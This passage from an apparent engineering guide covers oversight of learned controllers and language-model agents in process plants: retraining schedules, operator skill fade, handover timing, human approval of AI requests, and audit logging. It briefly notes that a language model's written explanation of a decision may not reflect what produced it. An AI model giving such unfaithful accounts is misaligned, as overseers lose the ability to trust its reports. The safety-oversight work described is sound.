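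Frequent retraining also creates more chances to install a bad model. If one new model in 50 is bad and the tests catch nine out of ten of those, daily retraining will install a bad model about once every 16 months, and retraining four times a year will do so about once every 125 years. This comparison understates the risk of the slower schedule, because a model that stays in place for three months can become outdated, and its replacement will differ more from it. But under daily retraining, each model runs for no more than 24 hours, so the operating record is mainly evidence about the training method and the guards around the model.

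For most plants, a frozen model with scheduled retraining is the better choice. The technical report TR 5469 is consistent with this, since it allows learning in operation only where the component can't affect safety. The owner can retrain early when a monitor detects a change, after checking that the cause isn't a faulty sensor. Daily retraining is easier to defend when data is scarce, tight limits keep a day of poor control from doing much harm, and a conventional controller is ready to take over, as at the chiller sites.

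An owner who rents a language model has less control over its versions. Vyas and colleagues list managing the model over its lifetime among the constraints on using such agents in process plants. The contract should fix the version and require the supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing it for the owner to repeat the tests on its replacement.

### Operators who rarely operate

Plants still depend heavily on people when something unexpected happens. Vyas and colleagues describe how operators combine alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and trends to find a safe operating mode without shutting the plant down. A learned controller takes over much of the routine work that keeps operators in practice. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators may lose the ability to run equipment manually and that false alarms may distract them, but give no measurements of either effect.

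Operators of the butadiene column at Yokkaichi used to make about 35,000 valve adjustments a year, or about 7,000 per crew if five crews shared the work equally. If each crew ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months, at four adjustments an hour, it would make 128 a year, less than 2% of the old amount. Practice shifts are still worthwhile, but they should include hard cases, such as sudden rain, because crews would learn little from steady running. Recording how long each crew takes to regain control would also give the owner the measurements that the guidance lacks.

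Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the situation. In the hot-water tank, which could warm by 1 °C a minute, the automatic monitor had to hand over at 78 °C. If an operator needs another five minutes to work out what is wrong and make the switch, the alarm has to sound at 73 °C. To run the tank hotter than 73 °C, the owner needs an automatic handover. *From Detection to Action* similarly passes control to the safety system if its agents can't find a safe plan within the time allowed.

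Approving each request in advance avoids the rush. It works well for slow decisions, and a person may know things the model doesn't, such as that the last delivery of timber was unusually wet. In Evonik's published method, operators review the recommendations before adjusting the plant, although the company is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically. Lindfors knew of no Finnish industrial site where AI changes the network without human approval. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* reports that human checks remain important where companies can't yet show that agents work reliably in production.

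But approval is weak protection if the approver has no independent information. In the invented kiln, an operator who sees a flat line at 60% has no reason to refuse a request based on it. Repetition weakens the protection further. If a controller makes a request every 15 minutes and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will approve about ten days of safe requests between dangerous ones, and their attention will very likely slip.

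An owner can measure how well operators screen requests by planting bad ones, with the limiter set to block any that operators approve. If operators refuse 12 out of 20, they probably miss about 40% of bad requests similar to the planted ones. Operator approval may still be worth having at that rate, but it doesn't justify loosening the limits or removing a separate sensor.

### What to record for an investigation

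The disagreement over the X-15 crash shows how much depends on the record. One group of researchers had no recorded data from the flight, so it had to assume how badly a control surface had failed. A plant can do much better at little cost. If the invented kiln ruined a load of timber, these records would let an investigator find out why:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings, and the values that the controller received | Whether the sensor or the input software was wrong |
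| The command requested, the command after the limiter, and the measured vent position | That the vents opened wider for 20 days while the humidity reading stayed flat |
| The model version and the limits in force | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Times of calibrations, cleaning, repairs and feed changes | When the humidity sensor was last known to be right |
| Alarms, refused requests, manual takeovers and calls from worried operators | Whether anybody had noticed something odd |
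| For a language-model agent, its instructions, the tools it used and the results they returned | Whether the agent ever checked the vents |

All the clocks used to timestamp records have to agree, or the investigator can't tell whether a command caused a change in the plant or responded to it. CISA and its partners note that a good audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one. A language model's written explanation of a decision is weaker evidence than the readings and tool results, because the explanation may not describe what produced the request.

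Storage is rarely a good reason to log less data. Saving the chiller agent's 50 measurements and 12 actions every five minutes, at eight bytes each, takes about 52 megabytes a year. The log should also run continuously. Some recorders save detailed data only for the minutes around an alarm, and in the RISE trial such a recorder would have saved none, because no alarm went off.
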